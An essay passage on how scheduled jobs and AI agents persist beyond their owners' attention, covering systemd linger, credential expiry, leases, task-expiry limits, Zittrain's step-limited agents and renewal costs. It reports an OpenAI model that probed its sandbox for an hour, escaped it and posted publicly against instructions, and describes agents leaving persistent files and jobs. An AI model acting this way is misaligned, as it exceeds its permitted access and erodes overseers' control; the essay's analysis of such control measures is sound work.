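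Debian still lets processes survive logout, according to *Systemd Linger* (2026), a post by a system administrator. The administrator has turned on the stricter setting for inexperienced users so that they can fix a misbehaving desktop program by logging out and back in. The post also describes "linger", an option that starts a user's background programs before they log in. Linger ended up switched on for the account of a friend who had been testing language-model programs on the administrator's server. The administrator presumes that an installation script did this without asking. If so, a script took the kind of step that Fedora's proposal wanted people to take deliberately.

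Some organisations are much stricter. Red Hat's *STIG*, a support article about a security standard, describes a timeout, usually 300 seconds, after which systemd kills everything an idle user started in that session, even if KillUserProcesses is "no". This would end a calculation that someone left running over lunch. None of these rules removes a line from a cron table, stops a system service or applies to a cloud function.

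### Credentials and leases

When a credential expires, the program that used it loses permission to act but may keep running. The blog post *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes a hypothetical weekly check that an agent scheduled for a user. Six months later, the job still runs with an access key replaced in April and reports to a chat channel archived in May. It can do little harm in this state, but it still costs money.

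When a credential expires, only the actions that need it stop. The folder job runs under a local account and needs no key to delete files, so it would keep running. Scheduled jobs also often renew credentials themselves, as they do with website certificates, and the expiry date then shows only that the renewal job is still working.

A lease is permission to run that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases for shared files in 1989. In their design, a server gives another computer temporary rights over a file, and if that computer crashes, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out. Home routers lend network addresses similarly. The advantage of a leased job over a cron job, which somebody has to find and delete, is that it ends on its own if everyone forgets about it.

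In both examples, however, the computer holding the lease renews it automatically, so the lease continues until that computer disappears, even if people no longer want what it does. P4′ requires a person to do the renewing, which is less common.

### Schedules that lapse

Recurring tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, expire seven days after they are created, then run one last time and delete themselves. Anthropic explains that this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". In March 2026, according to *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026), the limit was three days, and closing the program permanently deleted the tasks. Now tasks stop running when the session ends, but those that have not expired return if the user resumes it. Other coding tools have similar limits. WorkBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks* gives a limit of three days, and Qoder's documentation gives seven.

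A user who wants a task to last longer can cancel and recreate it before the deadline. Claude also has tools for creating and deleting tasks, so it could presumably do this every week if prompted to, without a person deciding on each renewal. For lasting work, Anthropic also offers desktop and cloud schedules. Both survive a restart, and the cloud ones run on Anthropic's machines even when the user's computer is off.

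The code-hosting service GitHub lets people schedule workflows, which are automated jobs stored alongside their code. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity. It also disables them by default when someone forks (copies) a public repository. The workflow file remains, and its owner can turn the schedule back on.

GitHub's rule relies on activity in a repository as a sign that somebody still cares about it, but a program can produce that activity. *Keepalive Workflow* is a free tool that makes a dummy change to the repository whenever 50 days have passed since the last change, so that scheduled workflows run indefinitely. Its users presumably want their workflows to continue when they install it, but they make that decision only once, and the workflows keep running after they have lost interest.

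| | When it applies | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| KillUserProcesses | The user logs out | Processes in that login session | Cron jobs, system services, programs in separate units |
| Expiring credential | A set date | Whatever access the credential gave | The program, and any access it has by other means |
| Claude Code's limit | 7 days after creation | The recurring task | Desktop and cloud schedules, and files the task changed |
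| GitHub's suspension | 60 days without activity | Schedules in a public repository | The workflow's file, and whatever it did earlier |

None of these fully meets P4′. Each covers one kind of program on one kind of host, and an agent with ordinary access to a machine can usually choose another kind.

### A limited lifetime for agents

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, wants a limit that would travel with the agent. In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he says agents need one because they can keep running when "whoever got it started might be long gone".

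A subscription normally provides a check on a program, because someone has to keep paying and the payments can be traced to them. But Zittrain notes that people can buy ten years of computing in advance, or put a program on a blockchain with enough money to keep it running, like the endowment for a cemetery plot. He imagines someone spending $500 on a bot that makes a particular person miserable wherever they appear online, which could continue after the buyer had forgotten the grudge.

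Zittrain's model is the internet packet, a small unit of data that routers pass along. Each packet carries a number called its time to live. Every router subtracts one and discards the packet if the result is zero, so a packet can't circulate forever when routes are misconfigured. The number has eight bits and can't exceed 255. He suggests that an agent should likewise pause after a certain number of steps until a human revives it. Some agents could have more steps than others, but the number would be visible, so people would question an agent that arrived with a million steps left.

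A packet's time to live counts steps, despite its name, so Zittrain's limit differs from P4′. With a limit of 1,000 steps and one step per run, a job that runs every five minutes would pause after about three and a half days, but a daily job would last for two years and nine months. Unlike a deadline, a step limit restricts how much an agent does rather than how long it keeps running. An agent that waits for months and then acts once, like Davis Lu's kill switch, could use very few steps.

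A limit is also easier to enforce on packets because routers do the counting. An agent may run on a machine whose owner does not want to stop it, so other services would have to check its label and refuse to deal with it once its steps ran out. Zittrain also wants agents to carry something like a licence plate, through which the authorities could reach the person responsible. He suggests capping the legal liability of companies that use such labels, to give them a reason to take part. A renewal scheme would need a similar way to identify the person it must ask.

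The faster a program can go wrong, the shorter its time limit should be. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers whose programs set their prices based on each other's. One charged 1 per cent less than its rival, and the other about 30 per cent more. On those round figures, each round of updates multiplied the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287. If both programs updated once a day, a $20 book would take about 46 days to reach $2.4 million, roughly the price that a man named Michael Eisen noticed. A seven-day limit on both programs would have stopped them at about $117, but a 60-day limit would have been too long to prevent the $2.4 million price.

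### What renewal costs

Many persistent programs are useful because they keep running. If a payroll job stops, people don't get paid. If a backup job stops, its owner may not find out until a disk fails. A stopped monitoring job is worse in one respect, because its owner sees no alarms, just as when everything is fine.

Shorter leases make it more likely that a needed job will lapse by mistake. Suppose each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of being missed because the right person is ill or has changed jobs. A backup that needs renewing once a year has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing in that year. If it needs renewing every week, the chance is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41 per cent. Weekly renewal would also give a company with 500 jobs 26,000 requests a year to handle, which would take nearly 870 hours at two minutes each.

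The host can avoid some of this by warning people before a job lapses and by pausing the job instead of deleting it. It can also set the limit according to whether it would be worse to stop a job that is still needed or to keep running one that isn't. A job that deletes files should probably stop if nobody answers the warning, while a backup should probably continue and send more prominent warnings.

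Getting people to think before they renew is harder. Zittrain notes that someone who wants to see a hamster dance on their screen will agree to whatever permissions the app requests. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* argues that asking for an end date at the start doesn't help much either, because people who want something done every week are optimistic about its future and tend to reply that it should just keep running.

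Let q be the chance that a person who gets a renewal request really examines the job, and assume that anyone who does so will spot a harmful one. Such a job then lasts, on average,

L / q.

If people examine every request, it lasts for one lease. Suppose instead that weekly requests become so routine that people examine only 1 in 20, while they examine half of those that arrive every 90 days. The harmful job lasts 140 days on average with the weekly lease and 180 with the longer one. The weekly lease takes almost thirteen times as many requests to save 40 days. (The numbers are invented, but some loss of attention seems likely.)

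Renewal has an advantage over review on delivery because the person renewing can see what the program has done. After a week of clean runs at five-minute intervals, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after the first hour. A request that listed the files a job had deleted would be much more useful than one that gave only the job's name. The folder job would still look harmless in its first four weekly requests, because it would not yet have deleted anything. But the first request after it deleted contracts could list them by name, and somebody might recognise them.

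Another way to save users' attention is to ask them only when something looks wrong. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can pause it so that the user can decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This was OpenAI's test of its own system. The monitor watches only the model's session, so a plain cron job that the model left behind would need a separate monitor.

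### What remains after a program ends

A deadline stops a program from doing more, but it doesn't undo what it has already done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats rollbacks, which void or reverse an agent's actions, as a tool that people would have to build separately. Some actions are easy to reverse. A bank can often return a payment, and an administrator can restore a deleted file if there is a backup. Information that other people have read and used is much harder to take back.

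In an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made in training, towards the end of a run, and called the method PowerCool. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and opened pull request 287 in the contest's public repository.

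OpenAI quickly closed the request, but several contestants had already read it and used the method in their entries. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite number 287. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Claude found the closed request and built on it.

The citations are public, so this part of the account doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone. They don't establish how much of the improvement came from PowerCool, and a faster way to train a small model is not a disaster. Still, a limit on running time would have made no difference, because the model's post was text, with no process to kill and no credential to revoke. It kept having effects because other people, and another AI system, chose to use it. It was not steering anything, so P4′ could have been true throughout. Each entrant who used the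 method decided separately to do so, much as each user of Tornado Cash does.

Agents can also use what earlier runs leave behind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI launched later found a message board other agents had set up and used what was on it. Ending an agent's run does not remove its messages from such a board.

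An ordinary settings file can do the same on a small scale. If someone types `/loop` in Claude Code without saying what to repeat, Claude follows the instructions in a file called loop.md, if there is one. Suppose an agent edits that file while working on something else. Any task the agent scheduled will expire within seven days, but the file has no expiry date. If a colleague types `/loop` the following spring, a new seven-day task starts and carries out instructions the colleague may never have read.
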